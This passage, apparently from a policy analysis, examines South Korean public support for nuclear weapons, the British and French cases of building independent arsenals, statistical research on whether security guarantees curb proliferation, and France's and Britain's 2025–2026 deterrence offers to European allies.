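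Much depends on how the United States would react. Advocates of a South Korean bomb who say Washington is too unreliable to trust have to admit that it may also be quick to leave. But if a president were willing to tolerate the bomb, as Trump's 2016 remarks suggested he might be, US troops could stay, sanctions could be mild, and much of the case against the bomb would weaken. A South Korean government could not be sure of the US reaction in advance, so it would be risking the alliance.

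### What South Koreans tell pollsters

The Asan Institute for Policy Studies has polled South Koreans since 2010 on whether their country should develop nuclear weapons, and a majority has always been in favour. In its February 2026 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people, published in *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), a record 80 per cent supported the idea and 14.3 per cent opposed it. The lowest support in the series is 54.8 per cent.

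Asan then repeats the question, each time adding a possible drawback: developing the weapon "could lead to international sanctions", could lead US forces to withdraw, or could require nuclear facilities and tests inside South Korea. The table gives the percentage in favour. In 2025 Asan added the question about facilities and tests.

| Year | No cost named | Possible sanctions | Possible US withdrawal | Facilities and tests |
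|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (March) | 70.2 | 63.6 | – | – |
| 2023 | 66.7 | 61.1 | – | – |
| 2024 | 70.9 | 61.7 | – | – |
| 2025 | 76.2 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| 2026 | 80.0 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 54.1 |

In the last two rows, South Korean support for the bomb rises in principle but falls when respondents are asked to consider the consequences. The fall may only reflect many more people giving no opinion in 2026. The answers for and against add up to 100 per cent in 2025 but not in 2026. Among those who took a side in 2026, about 70 per cent still wanted the bomb despite sanctions, 60 per cent despite an American withdrawal, and 61 per cent despite facilities and tests. All three shares are slightly higher than in 2025.

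The Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), a state-funded research body, found a much steeper drop. Support in its surveys fell from 71.3 per cent in 2021 to 69 per cent in 2022 and 60.2 per cent in 2023, as The Japan Times (2023) reported, before recovering to 66 per cent in 2024. In 2023 KINU also asked whether respondents would still want the bomb despite six possible consequences, such as sanctions and environmental damage. Support then fell to 36 or 37 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. KINU concluded that many earlier surveys needed rethinking.

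Wording probably explains much of the gap between the two institutes. Asan mentions something that "could" happen, while KINU asked people to accept the damage. Support also seems to fall further when the consequences are more specific. Lee and Kang cite an experiment in which support fell after researchers told respondents how much income they would lose and for how long. In a Seoul National University survey of 1,785 people, 37 per cent still wanted nuclear weapons under permanent sanctions (The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*). Close to two-fifths of the public may therefore be firmly committed, and perhaps as many again support the idea only until they are told the consequences.

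South Koreans prefer having their own nuclear weapons to the return of American ones. A survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, found that 71 per cent supported a South Korean arsenal and 56 per cent supported American nuclear weapons in the country (The Japan Times, 2022). When respondents had to choose, 67 per cent picked their own arsenal and 9 per cent the American weapons. In Asan's 2026 survey, 60.4 per cent favoured the return of American tactical weapons, but only 35.4 per cent would accept them in their own area. In 2025, 26.2 per cent of respondents in the region around Kunsan, where American nuclear bombs were once kept, were willing to host them, though Lee and Kang warn that only 97 people in the sample lived there.

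Specialists are much more hesitant than the public about South Korea acquiring nuclear weapons. Early in 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sent a questionnaire to more than 1,000 South Korean academics, officials, legislators and business leaders. Only 34 per cent of those who answered wanted South Korea to have the bomb, according to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*. At about the same time, Gallup Korea found 72.8 per cent of the public in favour (UPI, 2024). The other 66 per cent of specialists included people who were unsure, so the survey doesn't show a settled majority against, and those who responded may not be typical. The gap is still too wide to put down to method alone. Specialists also spend their time thinking about the drawbacks of nuclear weapons, which pollsters usually leave out of their questions.

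The latest survey came ten days after Trump cut the exercise. Gallup Korea interviewed 1,001 adults in the last week of August 2026 and found 65 per cent in favour of nuclear armament and 30 per cent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Support was lower than Asan's February figure, but the two pollsters word the question differently, so this doesn't show that support fell. It does suggest that the cut produced no great surge in support. Among supporters of President Lee's Democratic Party, 60 per cent were in favour, although Lee rules out the bomb. Gallup also found that 58 per cent of people who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war still wanted the bomb.

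### Do stronger American promises help?

In Asan's figures, support for a South Korean bomb rose between 2025 and 2026 even as trust in American protection grew, which suggests that distrust of Washington is not the main reason South Koreans want one. The share who believed the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose from 48.9 to 59.1 per cent, and the share who believed it would do so even at risk to itself rose from 41.8 to 49.5 per cent.

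KINU found the same combination of support for a bomb and trust in the American umbrella in the summer of 2025, when 71.3 per cent of South Koreans said they trusted the umbrella. Its lead researcher, Lee Sang-shin, said that the debate was "not necessarily rooted in distrust of the United States", according to *3 in 4 Americans back maintaining, increasing U.S. troop presence in Korea* (2025), a press report. Lee and Kang disagree. They attribute the high support for a bomb to dissatisfaction with the present arrangements, and they expect it to last until Washington takes more visible steps. Their evidence comes from early 2025, when trust was low, and the rise in trust since then counts against their view.

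Trends in national averages can't show whether trust in American protection affects support for a South Korean bomb, because the people whose trust rose may not be the people who came to want the bomb. An experiment can test this by changing what respondents believe about the protector and then comparing their answers. Lauren Sukin's experiment in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020) found that South Koreans who saw the American nuclear commitment as more credible became more likely to support a bomb of their own. She argues that a very credible commitment can be frightening, because a protector that is plainly ready to use nuclear weapons might use them too early or by mistake, and the war would take place in Korea. With its own arsenal, South Korea would depend less on that protector's judgement.

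Sukin argues that credible promises of nuclear protection frighten some respondents. This is what Snyder calls entrapment, the fear of being dragged into an ally's war, and it means that stronger promises don't always reassure. The evidence is from a survey, which measures what people say rather than what a government would do. It doesn't follow that weaker promises would reduce the demand for a bomb, since Leppo's survey found that an unreliable partner also damages trust in the alliance. The result makes most sense as an argument about the kind of promise. A stronger threat to use nuclear weapons may reassure people who fear abandonment and alarm people who fear entrapment, while giving the protected country a say in when its protector uses them could help with both fears.

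Consultation was meant to provide some of that say, and there is slight evidence that it worked for a while. In polls reported by the Korea Daily, support for a bomb if the North refused to disarm fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent after the Washington Declaration, then rebounded to 71.4 per cent. KINU's figures also dipped in 2023. Lee and Kang nevertheless think that the declaration and the NCG had no discernible effect on the public, though both may have calmed specialists. The dip lasted about a year, which fits either view, and other events in 2023 may have caused it.

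### Submarines and enrichment under President Lee

Lee's government does not want its own nuclear weapons or, so far, a political fight over them. "We cannot pursue nuclear armament ourselves," Lee said in June 2026, giving this as a reason to keep trying to disarm the North (Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*). The conservative opposition has gone further, but in September its leader in parliament focused on American weapons, seeking nuclear sharing and the return of tactical bombs (The Korea Times' *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence* (2026)).

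Lee has asked Washington for nuclear technology instead. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work with it on finding fuel for them. Washington also supported a process that could lead to South Korea enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civilian use, according to The Standard's *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. The submarines would carry conventional weapons, and their reactors would let them stay submerged for months and follow North Korean submarines. The current plan is to fuel them with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb.

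Enrichment and reprocessing matter more for the weapons debate than the submarines do. The machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and bringing natural uranium up to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In 1976 Washington forced Park to give up a reprocessing plant, and it has now agreed to discuss letting South Korea have one. With both technologies, South Korea would be much closer to latency, and the dangerous interval before its first weapon would be shorter. A shorter interval might reassure people who want a fallback, but it would also remove one of the better reasons for restraint.

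Little of this has happened yet. Follow-up talks stalled in the spring of 2026 over a delayed trade deal and American anger at Seoul's handling of a data breach at the online retailer Coupang (The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to announce nuclear-powered submarine road map soon amid stalled talks*). Officials met in June and agreed to move faster. In September South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it wanted to begin talks under Article 14 of its inspection agreement, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as powering a submarine. By the end of October no second round with Washington had been scheduled, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

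On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a strategy to start its nuclear-powered submarine project in 2027 and put the first submarine into service in the late 2030s. South Korea still has no agreement on fuel, according to *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026). Seoul hopes to get the fuel under a section of the US Atomic Energy Act that covers military cooperation, as Australia did for its own submarines, and to handle civilian enrichment separately. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, expects the party's non-proliferation advocates to ask for more conditions.

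South Korean talk of building a bomb could make those conditions harder to meet. Eliot Kang, who used to run non-proliferation policy at the US State Department, warned in June that it might complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Washington has kept some of the leverage it had over Park because South Korea still needs American consent and fuel.

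## When doubt led to an independent arsenal: Britain, France and the statistical record

The United States stopped Park Chung-hee from building a bomb, but two other American allies had already built theirs. Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and France in 1960. Britain later bought its missiles from the United States, while France left NATO's military command. Doubt about American protection contributed to both countries' decisions to build nuclear weapons, though it mattered less in Britain's case than the usual account suggests.

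### Britain, cut off and let back in

Britain began as America's partner in building the atomic bomb. At Quebec in August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work, and British scientists moved to Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory. In September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill, in a private memorandum, that the collaboration would continue after the war. He died seven months later, and almost nobody in Washington knew about the promise when Congress wrote its first law on atomic energy. The McMahon Act of August 1946 barred Americans from sharing information about atomic bombs with any other country, and *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) recounts that the maximum penalty was death.

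That October the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told a meeting of ministers that he wanted a British bomb with a Union Jack on it, according to an official who was there. He had just had an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart. In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five colleagues decided to build it. They did not consult the full cabinet, and the two ministers who had objected to the expense were absent. Britain exploded its first bomb off north-western Australia in October 1952.

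Britain then needed a way to deliver the weapon. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were making its bombers obsolete, and its economy was too weak to pay for every alternative. Lanoszka gives three reasons why Washington resumed its help. Eisenhower was more willing than Congress had been to share nuclear technology with allies. He also wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when he had threatened the pound to make Britain withdraw its troops from Egypt. Finally, the launch of Sputnik had frightened European governments into asking for more missiles and more say. In 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapons information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed their Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

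The new help made Britain dependent in a different way. It received 60 American Thor missiles, which British crews manned while the Americans kept custody of the warheads. It gave up its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and counted on buying Skybolt, an American missile that a British bomber could launch without entering Soviet airspace. Skybolt failed its early tests, and late in 1962 the Kennedy administration moved to cancel it, which would have left Britain with no dependable way to deliver its warheads in the future. That December, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, and agreed that Britain could buy Polaris missiles for its own submarines. In return, Britain would assign the submarines to NATO, except when its "supreme national interests" were at stake, and Macmillan agreed to consider joining the Multilateral Force.

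Some American officials wanted to go further. George Ball, a senior diplomat, urged President Johnson to use Britain's money troubles to talk the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, out of the Polaris submarines. Johnson declined because he wanted British forces to stay in the Middle East and Asia while he fought in Vietnam. By the early 1970s Britain had four submarines with 16 missiles each. It built the submarines and warheads itself but used American missiles, as it still does today with Trident. Lanoszka judges that Britain could have destroyed Moscow without anyone's permission. No American can stop a British prime minister from firing the missiles, but Britain would eventually have none without American help.

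An Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times says that cooperation with the United States resumed once Britain had its own technology. That is true of 1958, but by 1962 Britain depended on Washington again, this time for missiles.

Doubt about an American promise cannot explain Britain's 1947 decision to build the bomb, because the United States made no such promise until it joined NATO in 1949. British leaders remembered 1940, when France had fallen, the United States was neutral and German bombers were over London. Lanoszka names that experience as one motive and prestige as the other. The programme's chief scientist regarded the bomb as the test of a first-class power, and the official historian also describes a feeling that a great power had to have every major new weapon. Electoral politics had little influence, since the government kept the project secret from voters and most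 ministers. The McMahon Act probably affected how Britain built its bomb more than whether it built one.

### France, from Indochina to the Sahara

French officials set up the first working groups on a nuclear weapon at the end of 1954. That spring the United States had declined to use force, let alone nuclear weapons, to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. This disappointed French leaders because Eisenhower had just adopted a strategy that relied heavily on nuclear threats. The same strategy persuaded French generals that nuclear weapons would decide any war in Europe. France's chief of staff concluded that only countries with their own nuclear arsenals would keep some autonomy in defence and any real influence over the alliance's plans.

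The Suez crisis hardened this view. When France and Britain attacked Egypt in 1956, the Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Paris and London, and the United States made the two countries stop. Afterwards Britain resolved to stay closer to the Americans, while France resolved to depend on them less. France began building a test site in the Algerian desert in 1957. In April 1958 its prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960.

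De Gaulle, who returned to power that June, therefore inherited a programme that already had a test date. In September he wrote to Eisenhower and Macmillan proposing that France join them in directing Western strategy worldwide, including decisions on nuclear weapons, but he did not get what he asked for. By 1959 he was asking Eisenhower the question behind his later remark to Kennedy about New York and Paris. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, some four times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1966 de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's command and told the Americans to remove theirs from France, but kept France in the treaty.

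The first French working groups on a bomb met almost three years before Sputnik flew, so the Soviet missile threat to American cities cannot have started the program. It gave de Gaulle an argument for a bomb that France was already building. France did have earlier doubts about the United States, which had refused to back it in Indochina and had opposed it over Suez, but the North Atlantic Treaty covered neither conflict. An ally can trust its protector to defend its capital and still want its own weapon because the protector won't support it elsewhere.

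Status mattered too, especially to de Gaulle, but the programme began before he returned to power, under the Fourth Republic. Its governments seldom lasted a year, which also makes domestic politics an unlikely cause. Domestic politics mainly helped to keep the option open. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a European army, which included a heavily criticised clause that would have forbidden members a military atomic programme.

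Lanoszka, who thinks security was a primary French motive, has an economic explanation for why France stayed independent of American technology while Britain did not. Between 1950 and 1973 the French economy grew about twice as fast as the British one. By 1965 France was converting its surplus dollars into gold, which put pressure on the dollar, and Washington had little to threaten France with. French independence was not quite complete, however, because the first French nuclear bombers relied on American-built tanker aircraft to reach distant Soviet targets.

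Goldstein's *Discounting the free ride* adds China to the comparison. Britain, France and China could each have let a superpower pay for nuclear deterrence, but they put a low value on its protection and paid for their own weapons. Italy, Japan and West Germany were also second-ranking powers protected by a superpower, yet none of them built nuclear weapons.

### What the counts show

Lanoszka lists the states, other than the two superpowers, that had nuclear weapons programmes or plants to make bomb material between 1945 and 2012. The list dates weapons activity in 24 of them. Six had a formal treaty with the United States, and two of those got the bomb. Six of the other 18 also got it (China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa), so the success rate was one in three in both groups. The numbers are small, and the list counts Argentina as a treaty ally but not Brazil, though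 both belonged to the same pact for the Americas.

The dates are more revealing than the totals. The table sets Lanoszka's dates for the six allies beside the year each signed its treaty.

| Ally | Weapons activity | US treaty signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | from 1945 | 1949 | Bomb in 1952 |
| France | from 1946 | 1949 | Bomb in 1960 |
| Australia | 1956–73 | 1951 | Stopped |
| South Korea | 1959–78 | 1953 | Stopped |
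| Taiwan | 1967–77 and 1987–88 | 1954 (ended 1980) | Stopped |
| Argentina | 1968–90 | 1947 | Stopped |

On these dates, no state that began work after signing a treaty with the United States finished a weapon. Lanoszka warns that some of the dates are debatable. France's matters most, because if its weapons programme began in 1954, one of five allies that started under a guarantee succeeded. Washington did not stop all the others either. Lanoszka writes that Australia cancelled its project after the Labor Party came to power. Taiwan evaded American pressure for years and resumed work after the treaty had lapsed.

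### Statistical studies and their main difficulty

Several scholars have looked for the effect of a guarantee across many countries. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished three stages of proliferation, which were exploring the idea of a weapon, pursuing one and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate the risk that a country will take a step in a given year if it has not already taken it, and multinomial logit, which estimates how likely a country is to be at each stage. States without a great-power guarantee were more likely to move towards a weapon, and the association was strong. Economic development, outside threats and weak ties to the world economy were also associated with proliferation.

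In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that having a nuclear-armed defender made little difference to whether states had a weapons programme, but discouraged them from going on to acquire the weapon. Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combined statistics with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. A statistically significant effect may still be small, and Lanoszka cites a later stress test of such models in which alliances correlated only weakly with proliferation.

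Dan Reiter's 2014 study examined which kinds of security commitment prevent proliferation, but other scholars disagree about what it found. According to Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, Reiter found that stationing American troops on an ally's soil had no effect on its nuclear status, but that stationing American nuclear weapons there lowered the odds of proliferation. Lanoszka cites the same study as evidence that troops help. The first summary is more specific, and it counts against Lanoszka's own theory, which makes troops the main source of reassurance. Debs and Monteiro doubt the finding on troops, because fear of American withdrawal drove South Korea and Taiwan towards a bomb in the 1970s.

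Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so recoding one or two cases can change a result. Lanoszka objects that the usual dataset counts Indonesia as interested in nuclear weapons, largely because of its leaders' statements, but leaves out Japan, Italy and West Germany, which all sought plants that could make bomb material. Because those three were American allies, recording them as uninterested makes guarantees look more effective than they were.

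The harder problem is that protectors choose whom to protect. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 states face a serious threat. Without a guarantee, 30 per cent of the threatened states and 5 per cent of the other 60 would start a weapons programme. A guarantee halves both figures. The protector covers 30 threatened states and 10 safe ones.

| Group | Expected programmes | Rate |
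|---|---|---|
| 40 protected states | 30 × 15% + 10 × 2.5% = 4.75 | 11.9% |
| 60 unprotected states | 10 × 30% + 50 × 5% = 5.5 | 9.2% |

The guarantee cut every state's risk in half, yet the protected states look riskier. Researchers can correct for this by comparing states under similar threat, but the correction is only as good as their measure of threat. The error can also run the other way. If a protector accepts only obedient allies and drops those that misbehave, the guarantee will appear to have caused obedience that already existed.

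Phillips identifies another problem in *Securing guarantees*, a dissertation at the University of Texas. Most work takes the threats a state faces and the credibility of its guarantee as given, but a state's progress towards a bomb can change both. As her title puts it, proliferation "can strengthen great power commitments". An ally that starts a programme may receive a firmer promise as a result, and a dataset would then show strong guarantees alongside nuclear programmes. For these reasons, the studies give decent support to the view that guarantees reduce proliferation on average, but weak support to any estimate of how much.

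### Why most doubting allies stopped

Lanoszka argues that allies reconsider building nuclear weapons when American troops leave or look likely to. This explanation fits West Germany and South Korea well but Britain poorly, because Britain decided to build the bomb before it had an American guarantee to lose. Lanoszka also argues that threatening to end the alliance is a poor way to stop an existing programme, because fear of abandonment started it. He therefore considers economic and technological pressure more effective.

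Debs and Monteiro have a good answer to his objection. In their theory, a state builds a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. Willingness is close to the ally's rule set out earlier, since the security a bomb brings has to be worth more than it costs. Opportunity depends on whether an enemy would attack before the bomb is finished. A weak state that loses its protector may want a bomb more, but it also becomes easier to attack before it has one, so the threat of abandonment can still deter it from building.

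So threats should work on allies that are weak compared with their enemies. A stronger ally could build the bomb alone, so Washington has to win it over with troops, weapons or firmer pledges. Debs and Monteiro report that no weak state without a powerful protector has ever got the bomb. In an earlier article, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), they found that only two kinds of state have decided the bomb was essential: very powerful ones, and weak ones whose guarantees were not fully reliable.

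France is a difficult case for the argument about threats. It was far weaker than the Soviet Union, so an American threat to abandon it should have worked. But West Germany and an American army lay between France and the Soviet forces, and the United States could hardly have stopped defending France while still defending the Rhine. De Gaulle could therefore expel American troops in 1966 without losing much American protection. South Korea could not have done the same, because it directly faced North Korea.

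An umbrella too unreliable to satisfy an ally may still deter the ally's enemies from attacking its reactors. Vipin Narang, who later worked on the Nuclear Consultative Group, calls this "sheltered pursuit" in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). The state builds its weapons while a major power tolerates the work, even if it disapproves, because it has more important reasons to keep the state close. His examples are Israel and Pakistan under the United States, and North Korea under China.

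### The conditions for a bomb

Doubt was common among American allies but seldom produced a weapon by itself. Britain and France also had the means. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, and France had its own reactors and a tradition of nuclear research going back to Pierre and Marie Curie. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, finds that states better able to make nuclear weapons, through foreign help or their own capacity, are more likely to do so. France's help to Israel in the late 1950s is the best-known example of such help. Debs and Monteiro caution that suppliers tend to help states that are already trying hard, so the help may partly reflect determination. But South Korea in the 1970s was determined too, and Washington could stop it by blocking the sale of one French plant.

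The consequences of building a nuclear arsenal were easier to bear in the 1950s than they would be now. Britain and France broke no treaty by testing, because the NPT did not yet exist, and it later recognised them as nuclear powers. Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023) acknowledges that many of the earlier cases, especially in democracies, occurred when norms about nuclear weapons were less developed, but still expects allies to scrutinise their guarantees more closely if the United States retreats abruptly and unilaterally. Britain's finances were weak enough that Ball thought he could use them as leverage, but a state that had signed the NPT and depended on exports would have far more to lose than Britain did.

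The last condition was that the protector could not or would not stop the ally. Washington had leverage over Britain but gave it up for the sake of Vietnam. It had much less leverage over France. Its other priorities could also make it stricter. Lanoszka thinks the United States pressed Taiwan harder because it was courting China. It was more lenient with Pakistan, and continued aid through the 1980s while Pakistan helped it fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Congress had made the aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The president stopped certifying this in 1990, the year after the Soviet army left, and by then Pakistan could assemble a bomb.

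## Turning to a second protector: France's and Britain's offers to Europe

An ally that doubts its protector can look for a second one, which lets it hedge without building a bomb, breaking the NPT or leaving the American umbrella. Since 2025 France and Britain, the two American allies that built nuclear weapons, have offered other Europeans a closer connection to their arsenals. By October 2026 ten governments had joined a French scheme that President Emmanuel Macron calls *dissuasion avancée*, usually translated as "forward deterrence".

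The invented ally from earlier shows why a second protector is appealing. With 50 per cent trust in the United States, the ally builds a bomb, because the bomb prevents an average loss of 40 and costs 30. If there is a chance s that a second protector would come when the Americans do not, the ally is abandoned only when both stay away, and the average loss that a bomb would prevent falls to 40 × (1 − s). Once s is above 25 per cent, the ally is better off without the bomb. The second protector can therefore be much less reliable than the first and still change the decision, provided its help would be about as useful.

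### What France offers

Macron announced the scheme on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base of France's nuclear submarines. In his speech, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he said France would add warheads to its arsenal and stop publishing the total. He also invited European allies to take part in French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and host French strategic aircraft for limited periods. According to the French research institute Ifri, new consultation groups would discuss nuclear doctrine, how to manage escalation, and signalling in a crisis.

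The aircraft are Rafale jets that can carry a nuclear cruise missile. Macron compared them to submarines, which are safe because an enemy cannot find them. Jets scattered across the continent in what he called an archipelago of forces would be harder to destroy than those at a few French bases. *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, lists seven countries that might receive them: Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. Macron spoke only of deploying "elements" of the strategic forces, and did not say whether warheads would travel with the jets.

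In return, he wants allies to help fill three gaps in Europe's conventional defences:

- early warning, meaning satellites and radars that can detect and track incoming missiles;
- air defence against aircraft, missiles and drones;
- conventional missiles that can strike deep inside enemy territory, on which France is working with Germany and Britain.

Macron argues that Europe could face a major war in which nobody uses nuclear weapons, since nuclear-armed countries elsewhere have recently come under missile attack. France would then need a way to fight back short of a nuclear strike. He said openly that France would gain from the exchange.

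Germany is France's closest partner in this effort. On the day of the speech, the two governments announced a nuclear steering group and promised that German conventional forces would join French nuclear exercises within the year, along with joint visits to strategic sites (Euronews, 2026). The French president and the German chancellor chair the group together, according to Aylin Matlé's September 2026 RUSI commentary, *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*. She writes that German troops had never before taken part in such an exercise.

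### What France keeps for itself

Macron ruled out sharing the final decision to use nuclear weapons, its planning or its execution, and said that France alone would define the "vital interests" its nuclear weapons exist to protect. French presidents have always left these interests vague on purpose, though several have said they have a European dimension. Macron asked whether the survival of France's closest partners could be in danger without affecting France's vital interests, and left the question open.

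He concluded that there would be no guarantee "in the strict sense of the term", since a rigid one would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make France easier to predict. He added that the same is true of other nuclear alliances. That is fair, since the North Atlantic Treaty also lets each member decide how to help. But the United States, unlike France, has explicitly said that its nuclear forces protect its allies.

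The arrangement also gives hosts less to do than NATO nuclear sharing does. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz (2026), in *Macron's Nuclear Gamble*, point out that French crews would fly the French jets and that allies would mainly provide airfields and support. They think this could deprive allies of what their pilots and officers learn from preparing for the American mission. But the arrangement avoids the NPT objection to allied pilots carrying nuclear weapons in wartime, because only French pilots would carry them.

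It is not entirely clear whom the dispersal is meant to protect. War on the Rocks' *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence* cites the analyst Frank Kuhn, who thinks its likely purpose is to help French aircraft survive an attack on French bases. Macron's speech partly supports him, since it said dispersal would give the scheme "much value for us" before turning to its value for partners. But dispersal could also protect partners. If French nuclear jets were on a Polish airfield, Russia could not attack the airfield without attacking French forces, so the jets would act as a tripwire for as long as they stayed.

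### Who has joined

Eight countries had agreed to talks by the time of the speech. Norway followed in May and Finland in September. *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, lists the ten as Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Greece, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Italy, which hosts American bombs, declined to join. The three Baltic states, the allies most exposed to Russia, are not on the list, although *Norway will come under France's nuclear umbrella, leaders say*, a Reuters report published by Japan Today in May, had counted Lithuania among the countries under French protection.

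The members do not all want the same thing. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, welcomed the speech, saying Poland was "arming up together with our friends" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Norway's prime minister said that NATO and the United States would remain his country's main deterrent and that no nuclear weapons would be deployed there in peacetime. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also ruled out peacetime deployment. He told the Journal that Finland wanted information and involvement, and that the process would probably take 10 to 15 years.

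France deals with each partner separately, through ten steering groups. The Journal reports that defence officials in the partner countries call each other to compare what the French have told them. In NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, all the allies except France meet together and can hear what the United States tells the others. Separate talks let France offer each country a different degree of involvement, but they make it harder for the ten partners to press France together.

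### What Britain has added

Britain is one of the ten, but its closer nuclear cooperation with France began earlier. On 10 July 2025 the two governments issued the *Northwood Declaration* (2025), in which they agreed that any extreme threat to Europe would "prompt a response by our two nations". They did not say that the response would be nuclear. They also said that their nuclear forces, while independent, could be coordinated, and they set up a steering group under the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) notes that Britain had previously considered such coordination publicly only with the United States, and France with no one.

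The group first met in Paris on 10 December 2025, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration*. Macron said that senior British officials watched an exercise of France's nuclear air force that winter, which no British officials had done before.

Britain made its own offer in September 2026 to the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led military coalition founded in 2014. Its other nine members are Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, so it includes the Baltic states that the French scheme leaves out. The coalition can act without needing all 32 NATO members to agree.

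The offer began in an interview, when the Finnish newspaper Iltalehti asked the head of the Royal Navy, General Gwyn Jenkins, whether British nuclear forces would be the backbone of deterrence for the JEF. He said they would, because every member was in NATO and Britain's weapons were there for NATO as well as for Britain. ForUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying the Finnish broadcaster Yle, described this as a separate umbrella that could work without NATO's mutual defence clause, Article 5. *UK offers nuclear umbrella to Finland and other JEF members* (Jagnieża, 2026) also presented it as a new offer of protection.

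The British embassy in Helsinki then explained that the nuclear promise remained anchored in NATO and that Britain was not creating a new nuclear bloc, according to Centrum.cz's *Londýn vytáhl jaderný trumf proti Moskvě*. If so, the nine partners already had this promise. Rzeczpospolita suggested that it could still be worth something because Britain would be naming the countries it meant to defend, could plan and exercise with them in the north, and might keep its promise even if disagreement paralysed NATO. The embassy's explanation makes the third reason the most doubtful.

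On 10 November 2026 the navies of all ten JEF countries signed an agreement aboard a British aircraft carrier in Oslo. Allison (2026) reports in *JEF navy chiefs sign Northern Navies agreement in Oslo* that they will plan together before a crisis, repair and refuel each other's ships, buy compatible equipment and guard undersea cables and pipelines. They aim to act together early and pass to NATO command if the whole alliance mobilises, as Nordic Defence Sector also reported in *JEF countries sign agreement on deepened naval cooperation* (2026). All of this is conventional naval cooperation. Britain does not appear to have published a nuclear commitment to the JEF, so Jenkins's answer and the embassy's explanation of it remain the best evidence of what Britain is offering.

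### Whether France or Britain would come

De Gaulle doubted that an American president would trade New York for Paris. Nicole Grajewski, a Russia specialist at Sciences Po, told the Journal it was unclear whether Russia would believe that France would risk retaliation against Paris to defend Warsaw. War on the Rocks argues that France now faces the credibility problem that drove it to build a bomb.

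Macron's adviser Xavier Chatel replies that France shares a continent with its allies and the United States does not. This argument has some force if, as Press found, governments judge a threat by the power and interests behind it. A Russian army in Poland would worry French leaders more than American ones. But France also has more to lose from a nuclear war because it is a much smaller country, and its position west of Germany gives it some time to wait.

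French power is also limited. France has about 290 warheads and Britain 225, against some 4,400 for Russia and 3,700 for the United States, according to figures from the Swedish research institute SIPRI cited by Rzeczpospolita. But France does not need to match Russia to threaten terrible damage. Macron said that one French submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs dropped on Europe in the Second World War.

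The arsenals' smaller size matters more if Russia uses a single low-yield weapon. French doctrine rejects gradual nuclear escalation and allows only one warning strike. After that, a president would have to stop or launch a massive attack that would probably lead to France's destruction. A War on the Rocks article calls this doctrine too inflexible for defending allies. Grajewski, however, thinks the French arsenal may frighten Russia more than the American B61 bombs in Europe, because French missiles can reach Russia and she regards the B61s as mainly political assurance.

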